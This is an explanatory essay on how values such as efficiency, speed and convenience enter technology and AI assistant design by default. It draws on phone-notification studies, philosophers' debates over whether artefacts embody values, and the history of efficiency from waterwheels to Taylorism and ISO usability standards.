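# Values embedded in AI design: how efficiency, speed and convenience become default goods

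## What does it mean to say that a technology carries values?

The study of values in design concerns what people judge to be good when they decide what a product should do. It draws on philosophy, engineering and research into how people use computers. In artificial intelligence (AI), these decisions include how long a chatbot's answers run, whether it asks a question before starting work, and which numbers its maker uses to judge whether it has improved. Designers often make these choices on the basis of efficiency, speed and convenience, although nobody has argued for those values.

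Most smartphones have a "do not disturb" mode, which silences calls and alerts. RICELab (2016), a university research group, used it as an example in a blog post about designers' values, noting that the mode stays off until the owner turns it on. Turning it on takes little work. According to Apple's *How to turn Do Not Disturb off or on for iPhone*, the owner can tap an icon in a control panel or schedule the mode for set hours each day, and can choose people and apps whose alerts still get through.

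If the owner of a device leaves the default setting unchanged, anyone can reach them at any hour of the night. This default makes availability the normal condition and rest an exception that the owner has to arrange. The technology doesn't require it. Meta does the opposite for teenagers on Instagram, whose accounts go into a "sleep mode" from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. unless someone changes the setting. During those hours, the app mutes notifications, sends automatic replies and shows a reminder to close it.

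Turning off alerts has drawbacks as well as benefits, so phones should not necessarily arrive silent. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2016) asked 30 volunteers to turn off alerts on all their devices for one working day and compare it with an ordinary day. Half began with the silent day. Without alerts, people felt less distracted and more productive, but also less connected to their friends. They felt less able to reply as fast as others expected, which made some of them anxious. The researchers had planned a full week without alerts but dropped the idea because so many people refused to take part.

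The same phone setting can also affect people differently. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 students through eight assignments in an introductory programming course and asked them to silence their phones for about half of the work. Overall, students took fewer breaks per 1,000 keystrokes when their phones were silent, where a break meant five minutes or more without typing. Many students took fewer breaks, but a small number took more, and very few showed little or no change. The sample is small and the students had volunteered, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. If the pattern does hold, no single setting suits everyone, and whichever default a phone company chooses will favour some owners over others.

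### The basic terms

A value is something, such as availability or rest, that someone considers good and therefore a reason to prefer one option to another. A design choice is a decision between options that would all work. A default is what a product does when the user changes nothing.

Defaults matter because many people change nothing. Most of Pielot and Rello's volunteers described no deliberate way of managing their alerts, and an earlier study they cite found that only about one person in ten used finer controls, such as separate settings for each app. Most experiments in other fields also find that defaults affect what people choose, though the size of the effect varies widely and a few found none. A default is one kind of nudge, a change in the circumstances of a choice that tends to shift behaviour but is easy to resist, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Data Colada,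 a blog on research methods, describes published letters that put the average effect of nudges as low as zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones. The bloggers consider both the original and corrected averages meaningless because each pools results that are not comparable. Knowing what a particular default does therefore requires evidence about that default.

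An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or more likely for a given user. A phone affords a quiet night to an owner who knows about its silent mode and can find it, but hardly to one who has never opened the menu. Friction is any effort, delay or interruption between wanting a result and getting it. The taps needed to silence a phone are friction for an owner who wants to sleep, and the silence is friction for a friend who wants an answer. In this case, the default setting determines who bears the friction, and no setting removes it for both. Some designers add friction deliberately, as with the app time limits that Eddington and colleagues describe, which are meant to interrupt habitual checking.

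Efficiency is the ratio of an output to an input, and someone has to choose both before it can be calculated. Speed is how little time passes between a request and its result. A technology is convenient when it saves its user effort, attention or time in reaching a result. These qualities often occur together, but not always. An assistant that spends all night comparing insurance policies, and asks its user nothing, is convenient but slow. One that replies instantly with errors is fast, but it may be less efficient than a slower one if efficiency is measured as correct answers per hour of the user's working time.

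### Three claims that need different evidence

RICELab's post also mentions cathedrals, whose builders wanted to inspire awe and gave them long echoes that made speech harder to understand. Someone who says such a building "has values" could mean that its builders prized awe, a claim about people that letters, plans or contracts could support. The remark could also mean that the building does something good or bad to those inside, who feel small and have trouble following the sermon. We could test that by observing visitors, without knowing what the builders intended. Or the remark could mean that awe belongs to the building itself, even when it is empty.

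Philosophers call this last possibility an embodied value, meaning a value that belongs to the designed thing itself rather than to its designers' intentions or to what happens in use. More observation will not settle whether embodied values exist, because the disagreement is partly about what sort of thing can have a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, which Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues revised in July 2026, reports that most philosophers of technology reject the value neutrality thesis, the claim that only people and their choices contain values and technologies do not.

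People arguing about technology often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. RICELab infers from the "do not disturb" setting what its designers thought the normal experience of a phone ought to be. They may have thought so, but they may also have worried about missed emergency calls, left the phone ringing because phones had always rung, or never discussed the matter. The setting is good evidence of what happens to owners who leave it alone, but rather weak evidence of what its designers believed. People can also make the reverse mistake and infer good results from good intentions. Meta's description of sleep mode establishes what the app does at 10 p.m., but only a study of teenagers could show whether they sleep more because of it.

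### How developers make an AI assistant

Newer iPhones have an AI feature that can work alongside "do not disturb". According to Apple, when the owner turns it on, it lets important notifications through and silences the rest, except where the owner has chosen a setting for a particular person or app. A trained system sorts all other notifications by importance. The sorting depends on how Apple built the system, and the iPhone has no setting for changing it.

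An AI assistant, a program that answers requests in ordinary language and can often carry out tasks such as booking a trip or writing software, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer gathers a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, and has the model predict each next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

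Preference training adjusts the model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts how raters would score a new answer, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Developers also train on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests.

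Alongside the training, the developer writes rules for the assistant's behavior, such as what it should refuse, how much it should explain, and when it should stop and ask. These rules can reach the model as guidance for raters, as training material, or as instructions placed before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A design team builds the interface, including the text box and buttons, the default settings, and any request for permission before the assistant acts. The company also decides how to judge whether a new version is better than the old one. It might measure correct answers on a test, approving clicks, seconds of waiting, the cost of each reply, or the share of users who come back the following week. A version that does badly on the chosen measures goes back for more work, so the measures shape every earlier stage.

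Suppose a user asks for an application letter and the assistant writes one immediately, without asking what the user wants to say. That is a default, like the ringing phone, but nobody may have decided that the assistant should handle letters this way. Raters may have preferred finished drafts to questions, a written rule may have discouraged delay, or the team may have noticed that users leave when an assistant asks them questions.

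### Why these values are hard to notice

Efficiency, speed and convenience look like technical quality partly because of how engineers work. In the standard picture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, designers start with somebody's needs, turn them into a list of things the product must be able to do, and turn that list into exact specifications. An engineer may then have a target such as "first words on screen within one second". The work is judged by whether it meets that target, and why one second mattered was a question for an earlier stage. Often no client raised the need, since engineers define many of their tasks themselves. RICELab objects to this, noting that a team that regards a short delay in receiving an email as a problem will build a solution, even though not everyone sees the delay that way.

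Calling a design the best one also hides a choice. Products have to meet several criteria at once, and in 2005 the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that combining these criteria is like combining votes. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no general method of merging individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and the same problem arises when design criteria take the place of voters. Suppose a team ranks three versions of an assistant A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on accuracy; and C, A, B on privacy. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria produces no winner. The team can resolve this by giving speed more weight, which may well be sensible, but the extra weight is the team's choice and doesn't follow from any measurement of the three versions.

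Some version of these values is also easy to measure. Eddington and colleagues could tell from keystrokes, recorded to the millisecond, when a student stopped typing, but not whether a student with a silent phone missed a message from home. To learn about connection and anxiety, Pielot and Rello had to use questionnaires and interviews, which take longer and give less precise answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a related argument from critics of risk assessment, who say that attention to risks experts can calculate, mainly to health and safety, has pushed "soft" social and psychological effects out of the evaluation of new technologies. The argument seems to apply to product design too. A team that reviews its product every week will tend to review what it can count every week, which is much more likely to include response time than rest or friendship.

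Finally, users ask for these things, often for good reasons. Three people declined to take part in Pielot and Rello's single day of silence because their workplaces expected them to be available at all times. In an older experiment that Pielot and Rello recount, 20 office workers turned off email alerts for a week. They knew that the alerts disrupted them, but they valued knowing what had arrived, and all of them turned the alerts back on afterwards. A designer who concluded from this that people want alerts would be responding to real demand.

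Still, what people ask for depends on what they have tried and on what others expect of them. After a day without alerts, 22 of Pielot and Rello's 30 volunteers said they planned to turn some off, and two years later half of the participants were still keeping to their plans. Six had told their superiors about the experiment beforehand and asked permission to take part. People in that position may want instant alerts less because they like speed than because their manager expects instant replies. RICELab argues more broadly that most people adopt a technology because it is how they reach one another, whether or not they share its builders' values.

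## Can a technology hold values, or do only people?

Suppose a team building an AI assistant has a target of showing the first words of a reply within one second. The engineers copied the number from an older search product, and the people who chose it have left the company. Nobody on the team has argued that a fast reply is better than a slow one. But the team drops versions that miss the target because they work through a problem before writing, so users get an assistant that answers immediately and checks little.

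Speed might be a value of this assistant, only of certain people at the company, or of neither. Philosophers of technology disagree about such cases because they disagree about what it takes for an object to have a value. Most of their examples are simpler than a copied speed target because someone wanted the result.

### The low bridges of Long Island

The best-known example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 paper by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road, park and bridge building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were built low because Moses wanted to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have trouble reaching the beaches, while white car owners could drive there freely. The bridges would keep this effect long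 after Moses was gone.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual. Caro had based it on interviews with an engineer who had worked for Moses and with a regional planner, who spoke to him almost half a century after the event. Buses and trucks could not legally use parkways of this kind, whatever the height of the bridges. If that is right, the rule kept them out, and the bridges at most made the rule harder to reverse. Joerges also shows that scholars changed the details as they repeated the story, making Moses an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beach. Steve Woolgar, a sociologist of science, had complained in 1991 that Winner treated one contested effect of the bridges as a settled fact. In 1999 Woolgar and Geoff Cooper classed the story among their field's urban legends.

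Part of Winner's argument holds even if his story about the bridges is false. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) points out that philosophers usually debate the value neutrality thesis in a strong form, that artefacts *cannot* have values. A merely possible counterexample would refute that claim. But the story is poor evidence that designers do build prejudice into roads, or that they do it often. City benches with bars between the seats are a safer example, because hardly anyone doubts that the bars are there to stop homeless people from lying down.

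Resolving the historical dispute would not resolve the philosophical one, either. Even if Moses did everything Winner described, the prejudice may have been only in Moses, not in the bridges.

### Pitt's defence of neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt takes that view, and he has company outside philosophy. The American National Rifle Association's slogan is that guns don't kill people, people do. The mathematician Hannah Fry, whom Heyndels quotes, makes a similar point about GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Pitt is unusual in having argued for neutrality at length. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

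1. If an artefact contains a value in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify that value from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values from artefacts.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

An artefact here is an object that people make to do something. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He doesn't defend the first premise directly, but it fits his pragmatism, the view that a distinction means nothing unless it makes a practical difference.

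To support the second premise, Pitt challenges readers to point to the value in an engineering drawing of one of Moses's overpasses. The drawing gives both the clearance and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and nothing on it marks one as a human value and the other as a measurement. The finished bridge doesn't show the value either, since it consists of stone and pavement. Pitt also asks whose values Virginia Tech's football stadium is supposed to contain, since people see the same object differently. The university's president may regard the stadium as a source of prestige, while a player regards it as a step towards a professional career.

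The words "in a trivial sense" are there because Pitt accepts that engineers' decisions involve values. He borrows the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 point about science that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. Miller illustrates it with a new and cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling. How sure engineers must be that the method is safe depends on how they weigh safety against cost, and the finished ceiling reflects that weighing. Pitt agrees, but adds that the same is true of every human decision, so we learn nothing special about technology from it. In *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) had already said to look instead at the people who decide which materials and tools to use, and at the values involved in their decisions.

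To explain the one-second target, Pitt would look for a person who valued speed. Perhaps the engineer who copied the number preferred fast replies, or the manager who kept it did. If both acted from habit, it is hard to find anyone who endorsed speed, although users get the same hasty assistant. Pitt could answer that dropping a slow version is an action, and that somebody must have preferred the result. That seems right, but they may only have wanted to pass the company's test, which isn't the same as valuing speed.

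### Can anyone find a value in an object?

Miller rejects both premises. Pitt seems to conflate whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Pitt's definition may also rule out values in objects from the start, since it is unclear how a bridge could contain an endorsement. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, as more desired or closer to how things ought to be. Values in objects may even be more effective when people don't notice them. Most people who sit on a divided bench never think about how the bars keep someone with nowhere to sleep from lying down.

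Miller argues that people can nevertheless find such values. Designers sometimes write them down. The documents for a computer game environment that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Where no documents exist, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function involves that value, performing the function well requires certain physical features, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. People can read the stadium in several ways but not in any way they like, just as a dozen shabby benches around a field would not pass for a monument to football.

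Miller's reply to the charge of triviality is that material things last. The main example is Moses's bridges, which weakens the point if the story about them is false, but the New York subway also illustrates it. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving the water pipes and cables around it. Organisations similarly hesitate to replace old software because the programmers who wrote it have left and nobody is sure what each line is for. On a smaller scale, a speed target can remain in use after the people who chose it have gone.

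The target doesn't satisfy Miller's rule, because something other than a love of speed could justify it, such as showing users with a quick first word that the program hasn't crashed. It could still qualify another way, since Miller offers the rule as only one way for an artefact to qualify. The definition of a value is broader, and a number that the team uses to rank versions seems to be a basis for ranking, whether or not anybody is fond of it.

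Heyndels agrees with Miller that technologies can have values, but argues that Miller's reply to Pitt fails. One of Miller's examples is a blind admirer of archery who values excellence in it but cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels answers that the admirer might well recognise one from how the archer talks, how steadily they draw the bow or how long they take to shoot. Pitt also doesn't need to claim that *everyone* can identify a value. Only a programmer could tell from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but that is enough to make the fact identifiable, and values that escape notice can be identifiable too. To refute Pitt's first premise, Miller would need an example of an artefact with a value that nobody could identify, and doesn't give one. Written documents and warning signs don't refute the second premise either, since Pitt can say that the paint and metal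 are neutral and that human readers supply the meaning.

Heyndels argues that Pitt wrongly treats an artefact as a mere physical object. Nobody will find a value in a bridge described only as stone with a certain mass and shape. Such a description also can't distinguish a good hammer from a defective one, because that requires knowing what hammers are for. Researchers routinely identify the functions of artefacts. Historians search records to learn what Moses meant his bridges to do, and sociologists study effects that nobody planned. Heyndels sorts functions by whether anyone intended them, and by whether they explain why the object exists or only contribute to some larger system.

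| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps explain why the object exists or stays in use** | A sea dike protects people from floods | A football shirt strengthens ties among supporters |
| **Contributes to a larger system** | The dike works with pumps and canals to control water | A camera that tracks white faces but not Black ones adds to racial inequality |

The speed target could have both kinds of unintended function. Instant replies may keep users coming back, which would help explain why the product still exists. They may also lead office workers to send out text that nobody has checked, which would contribute to a larger problem. An investigator could establish either effect by studying users, without asking what the engineers wanted.

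A test can show that a camera follows some faces better than others, but calling this unfair is a moral judgement. Pitt could therefore accept every finding about the camera and still insist that the judgement belongs to the people judging the camera. Heyndels explains how we identify functions more fully than how we get from a function to a value.

### Values that designers put there

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes had proposed a definition in 2014 that ties values closely to design. On their account, an artefact embodies a value V when three things are true:

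- its designers designed it for V;
- it is conducive to V, meaning that using it properly in suitable circumstances achieves V or contributes to it;
- it is conducive to V *because* they designed it for V.

A sea dike meets all three conditions. Engineers design dikes for safety from flooding, dikes do make people safer, and they do so because of that design. A bread knife can kill someone, but it doesn't embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. For the same reason, it doesn't embody health, even if slicing bread helps somebody eat well. Designers intend a pacemaker to improve patients' lives, but a badly made one doesn't, so it doesn't embody that value.

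This gives three kinds of value. An *intended* value is one the designers aimed for. An *embodied* value is one they aimed for and that the object serves when used properly. A *realised* value is one that comes about in practice. A self-driving car that kills someone in exceptional circumstances may still embody safety, even though safety was not realised on that occasion. The distinction is meant to tie embodied value to the object itself. If I promise you my umbrella, I have a reason to look after it, but that reason comes from the promise, not the umbrella. Van de Poel thinks that intentions and accidents can similarly mislead us about which values an object embodies.

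In 2020 van de Poel extended the definition to AI. Many technologies already work only as part of a larger system of technical artefacts, human agents, and institutions, by which he means the rules that people follow. AI systems add artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act on their surroundings and adapt to them, and technical norms, which are the coded rules that govern those agents. People have values but do not embody them, because nobody designed them. The other four components can embody values. Van de Poel suggests that even an informal custom, such as keeping to the right on a busy pavement, may embody convenience. A whole system embodies a value when the parts people designed for that value make the system conducive to it, so not every part has to share the value.

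In the assistant, the servers and screens are technical artefacts and the language model is an artificial agent. The one-second target is an institution, a rule engineers must obey to get their version released. If a programmer enforces it with code that cuts off the model's preparatory work, that code is a technical norm. Distinguishing these parts helps show where a team would have to make changes. Because artificial agents adapt, they can also lose a value their designers gave them, which van de Poel calls disembodying. He therefore recommends constant monitoring and redesign, and suggests that designers might prevent the system from altering some technical norms.

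It is harder to say whether the assistant embodies speed. The engineers designed it to start quickly, and it does. Van de Poel and Kroes contrast a dike, whose function can hardly be separated from safety, with a knife, whose function of cutting is separate from health. The target resembles the dike if starting quickly is a value in its own right, but the knife if the value is the time users save, because the team was trying to hit a number and had no view about anybody's time. The answer depends on what intention we attribute to engineers who inherited the target and never thought about it.

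Van de Poel discusses harmful results that nobody intended. A recommendation system may keep showing people opinions they already hold, though its makers only wanted to serve their customers. In his view, the system fails to embody truth rather than embodying untruth, and once the harm keeps happening, the designers must redesign it. Likewise, a hasty assistant would fail to embody accuracy rather than embody carelessness. If the team then reviewed the speed target and deliberately kept it for the users' benefit, speed would arguably become an embodied value without any change to the code.

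### Values in what an object lets people do

Results like that last one bother the philosopher Michael Klenk, who raises two objections. The first is that designers' intentions are hidden, and the finished object is as poor a guide to them as the phone's default setting was. A maker might choose wood for a part because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Design documents help when they exist. The second is that another manufacturer might copy the object exactly for different reasons, and then two identical objects would embody different values. This is close to what happened with the speed target, which one team chose and another copied.

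Klenk's other objection is that embodied values could never change, because nobody can alter what a designer intended. Yet people find new uses for old objects, such as listening to sermons on portable cassette players. Ideas of what is good also change. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, note that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only with the energy transition.

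Defenders of intentions have replies. Van de Poel treats a new use, once people explain it to others, as a kind of redesign. Heyndels separates the function an inventor intended from the functions later users intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to kill people, but others have deliberately used it to do so. These replies deal fairly well with changes in use, but they do less about hidden intentions, because they add more people whose intentions somebody has to discover.

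Klenk's alternative starts from affordances. An artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome (a positive value) or to oppose (a negative value). Even an assault rifle that nobody fires embodies a negative value, because it gives people the ability to kill easily.

The obvious worry is that objects would have far too many values if their values depended on what they let people do. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer kills his victim with a spoon over many years. It would be odd to condemn spoons just because they make killing possible. Klenk answers that we should judge an object by what it lets normal users do in normal circumstances. We should also ask, he says, how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He admits there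 is little hope of defining "normal" without making value judgements.

Klenk's account applies easily to the copied target. An assistant that starts writing within a second lets a busy worker get a draft between two phone calls, but it also lets the worker send a client advice that nobody has checked. There is reason to welcome the first ability and oppose the second, so the product embodies both values, regardless of who copied the target or why. This makes Klenk's account better suited than van de Poel and Kroes's to values that enter a design by default. However, it provides no way to weigh the good ability against the bad one, so a team would still have to argue about that.

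Klenk's account also has trouble with default settings. Workers can join a pension scheme or stay out of it whether their employer enrols them automatically or waits for them to apply, so both arrangements give them roughly the same abilities. Yet *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) cites a 37% increase in participation among eligible private sector workers in the United Kingdom after schemes changed to automatic enrolment. Tollon therefore amends Klenk's account by grading affordances by their *force*, from those that merely invite an action to those that almost demand it. The ringing phone is a similar case, because its owner has the same options under either default but leaving the default in place takes no effort, and so is an assistant that shows a finished letter before the user has decided what to say.

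Tollon's other amendment is that affordances can be more or less *meaningful*, depending on a person's history and concerns. A path may be a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another. An instant draft probably has a stronger pull on someone with a deadline in ten minutes than on someone writing to a friend. These amendments make the account more realistic, but they also make part of the explanation depend on the users rather than the object. Tollon accepts this but maintains that what the object makes possible stays the same for everyone, just as a glass of water is drinkable whether or not anyone is thirsty.

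### Is "embedding" the wrong picture?

Some scholars of science and technology think it is a mistake to look for values inside objects. Computer code consists of instructions, whereas values are what people consider important and keep reinterpreting. Respect for persons, for example, is an old idea, but until the 1970s it was not taken to mean that doctors must get patients' consent before using them in experiments. In these scholars' view, which they call co-production, technologies and values shape each other, so a value is not something fixed that a designer can put into a product.

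Tollon gives a good example, although not in support of this view. Makers of microwave ovens first sold them as high-tech equipment for single men, next to the video recorders. Later, they changed the colours and sold them to women as kitchen appliances. Ideas about men and women therefore shaped the oven. The oven also changed what people could expect of dinner, because it made frozen meals for one practical and eating alone much more convenient. *On Guns and other Devices* similarly observes that refrigerators are large in America because families drive to the shops, and often small in European cities because many people live alone and walk.

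The critics' strongest AI example is a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was explicitly gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers compete hard for young women's attention, so showing them advertisements costs more, and a system built to get the most from an advertising budget showed the job advertisement to more men. The ordinary goal of keeping costs down produced this disparity through an auction and the plans of other advertisers, so someone reading the code would find no preference for men in it.

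The critics also discuss Iron Dome, the Israeli anti-missile system designed to protect Israeli lives. If attackers learn to overwhelm it with large numbers of rockets on short flights, it protects fewer people even though nobody has changed its code. The critics ask whether the value has left the code. Van de Poel could reply that the system still embodies protection but no longer fully realises it. His account also counts people and rules as parts of an AI system, so he and his critics disagree less than their wording suggests. The critics are right, though, that "embedding" makes rewriting the code look like the natural remedy, when in the advertising case a programmer could study the code for a long time without learning why it costs more to advertise to women.

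Someone taking this approach to the one-second target would look at what happened after the release. People who get instant answers come to expect them and complain about slower versions. The company takes the complaints as proof that its users value speed. By then it would be hard to say whether that value belongs to the product, the company or its customers. Co-production explains better than the other accounts how a value nobody chose can come to look like everyone's preference, but it is less useful to a team that has to judge a product before anybody has used it.

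### What designers are responsible for

Pitt worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for what they themselves have done. Miller replies that people can use the claim that technology is neutral as an excuse equally well. Arms dealers say that they only supply tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote after the war that he had exploited technicians' blind devotion to their tasks, and that technology's apparent moral neutrality had left them without scruples. But neutrality doesn't imply that designers are innocent. If values lie in decisions, as Pitt holds, then designers are as responsible for their decisions as users are for theirs, including the decision to keep a number that somebody else chose.

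Under van de Poel and Kroes's definition, designers are responsible for the values they intend to build in and for making the product well enough to serve those values. Van de Poel adds a duty to redesign when harm keeps recurring. A team can still honestly say for a time that it didn't know about the harm, and his demand for monitoring is meant to shorten that time. Heyndels is stricter, arguing that ignorance can itself be blameworthy and that people who make new technologies for large numbers of users have a heavy responsibility to assess the possible harm.

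Klenk asks engineers to find out, mostly before release, what a product will make people likely to do, and then to ask whether that is desirable. Good intentions would not excuse a team that skipped this work. Under Tollon's amendment, the team also has to study the product's defaults, because a list of everything users *can* do does not show what the product pushes them to do. One way to organise this work is value sensitive design, a method for examining, during development, the values of everyone a technology affects.

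The co-production view spreads responsibility more widely, to the managers who set targets, the businesses that buy advertising and the officials who write the rules. The danger is that each can blame the others. Supporters of the view conclude instead that engineers and computer scientists should not settle these questions alone. *On Guns and other Devices* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It holds that technical knowledge limits which designs will work, but that within those limits political authority should prevail over technical authority.

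## How did efficiency, speed and convenience become aims of design, and when are they good?

Speed targets such as "first words within one second" have a precedent in experiments that search companies ran in the 2000s to find out what a fraction of a second was worth to them. The results gave the companies a financial reason to value speed. Efficiency became an aim of design much earlier, when engineers began measuring the performance of waterwheels. Convenience has drawn more attention from philosophers than from engineers, and most of those philosophers have been critical of it.

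### From waterwheels to office work

In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton built model waterwheels to learn how to get the most work from a given flow of water. He varied the size of the wheel and the shape and position of its paddles, and compared input with output. *The Mantra of Efficiency* (Alexander, 2008) traces the idea of efficiency from simple machines like these to its later use as a recipe for success. Sutton (2009), in a review of the book, describes larger efforts that followed, including 1,381 waterwheel experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in 1830. In Paris, Gérard-Joseph Christian and his colleagues considered a machine perfect if it produced the most with the least waste, and Christian hoped that such machines would free workers from unpleasant labour.

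A waterwheel's input and output are both amounts of energy. The wheel can't deliver more energy than the falling water supplies, so its efficiency is between 0 and 100%, and two careful engineers will get the same figure. Someone still has to decide that turning a millstone counts as output and warming the axle doesn't, but millers are unlikely to disagree about that.

People in offices do argue about when efficiency is good. Suppose a clerk works eight hours a day answering people who dispute their bills. The clerk sends 20 letters a day, and 70% of them settle the matter. After the office brings in an AI assistant to draft the letters, the clerk sends 40 a day, but only 30% settle the matter, so the number of settled cases falls from 14 to 12. Suppose also that each recipient spends ten minutes on a letter.

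| Output divided by cost | Before | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per hour of the clerk's time | 2.5 | 5 |
| Settled cases per hour of the clerk's time | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Settled cases per hour of the recipients' time | 4.2 | 1.8 |

All these figures are correct, but the office can't say whether the assistant made it more efficient until somebody chooses which output and which input to measure. Changing the input can reverse the result again. If the clerk got through the 40 letters in six hours, the office would settle two cases per hour of the clerk's time, which is better than before, although two fewer people a day would get an answer. The number of letters that settle nothing has also risen from 6 to 28. Some of the people who receive them will write back, and a manager who counts letters will count the replies as more output.

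Efficiency depends just as much on which resources are counted. Technology and Society's *Efficiency Versus Creativity as Organizing Principles of Socio-Technical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a home assistant that switches on the lights by voice. It saves its owner from reaching for a button, but it depends on networks and server farms that use a great deal of energy.

### Taylor's system

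The American engineer Frederick Taylor applied the ratio to people. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) complained that many workers deliberately did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work. He wanted managers to study each task, work out the best method and train workers to follow it. He wrote that the man had come first in the past, but "in the future the system must be first".

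Taylor's best-known example is a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. In Taylor's account, a man with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to pick up the iron, when to walk and when to rest. Taylor reported that Schmidt went from loading about 12.5 tons a day to 47, while his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since accused Taylor of embellishing the story. By Taylor's figures, Schmidt's output nearly quadrupled for about 60% more pay, and the company's wage cost per ton fell from roughly nine cents to four.

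Taylor thought that both sides gained. Machines had made shoes so cheap, he wrote, that working people who used to buy perhaps one pair every five years now bought one or two pairs a year, and the shoe industry employed more people than ever. This is still the best case for efficiency in production. People who once went barefoot had shoes because somebody found a way to make them with less labour.

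But Taylor also recorded, without seeming to notice what it implied, that slow work could be efficient for the worker. He overheard a twelve-year-old golf caddy explain to a newcomer that caddies should lag behind their players because they earned by the hour. The boy had worked out his own ratio, with pay as the output and effort as the input. Taylor wanted to change how people earned so that worker and employer would want the same thing. When their interests coincide, it matters little whose ratio a manager uses. Taylor said that they always coincide in the long run, which made it easy to treat efficiency as a neutral, scientific aim.

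He also claimed that the same principles would work in homes, churches, universities and government departments. After the consultant Harrington Emerson told a 1910 hearing on the railroads that efficiency could save them a million dollars a day, the public took up the word with enthusiasm. Sutton quotes Alexander's finding that by 1915 it was appearing in headlines, advertisements and church bulletins, and that people were applying it to diets and to bringing up children.

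### Who chooses the output?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought this spread had no natural end. In a 1954 book that appeared in English as *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have rationally developed to be as efficient as possible in any field, including industry, propaganda and sport. He argued that once someone can show that one method is the most efficient, the others drop out and nobody really makes a choice. Technology and Society summarizes his later view of technology as a system that pursues efficiency whatever the consequences and has no purpose beyond its own expansion.

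The letters office shows a problem with Ellul's account of how methods get adopted. No one can select a method for its efficiency until someone has decided what counts as output, so somebody did choose, even if they did so by buying software that counts letters. Ellul is more convincing about what happens next, when people who see the count every morning may stop asking what the letters are for.

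The philosopher Andrew Feenberg is more hopeful than Ellul because he thinks people can change that choice. Several designs will usually work, and engineers can't choose between them on technical knowledge alone. They choose according to a "technical code", his term for a social priority that has been written into ordinary specifications until it looks purely technical. His example is the boiler on American steamboats. Explosions killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century, while owners resisted the cost of safer boilers. After Congress imposed rules in 1852, safety became part of what engineers meant by a boiler. Nobody now describes a safety valve as a sacrifice of efficiency, because people no longer consider a boiler that explodes a cheap way of making steam.

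In Feenberg's argument, efficiency is still valuable within a technical code that people have reason to accept. If two methods achieve the same result and treat everyone equally well, it is hard to defend the one that burns more fuel. *Slaves and Nazis*, a review of Alexander's book in Times Higher Education, objects to the book's suspicion of efficiency in general, pointing out that the world will need much more efficient machines and behaviour to deal with climate change.

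The title of that review also points to the main objection, that efficiency isn't good in itself. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that slave plantations in the American South were more efficient than free farms. Other scholars attacked the calculation, but even if it was right, it only compares the crops produced with the land, labour and capital used. It leaves out the harm to the enslaved people who did the work. If efficiency were good in itself, the plantations' efficiency would make that harm slightly less bad, and it doesn't.

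### How efficiency became part of usability

Software designers met efficiency in a more modest form, through ergonomics, the study of how people interact with equipment and their surroundings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, set out a definition of usability for office computer screens in 1998. According to ISO's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), a product is usable to the extent that specified users can achieve specified goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context. Effectiveness means how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency is then effectiveness divided by what it took to get there:

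- human efficiency = effectiveness ÷ human effort
- temporal efficiency = effectiveness ÷ time
- economic efficiency = effectiveness ÷ cost

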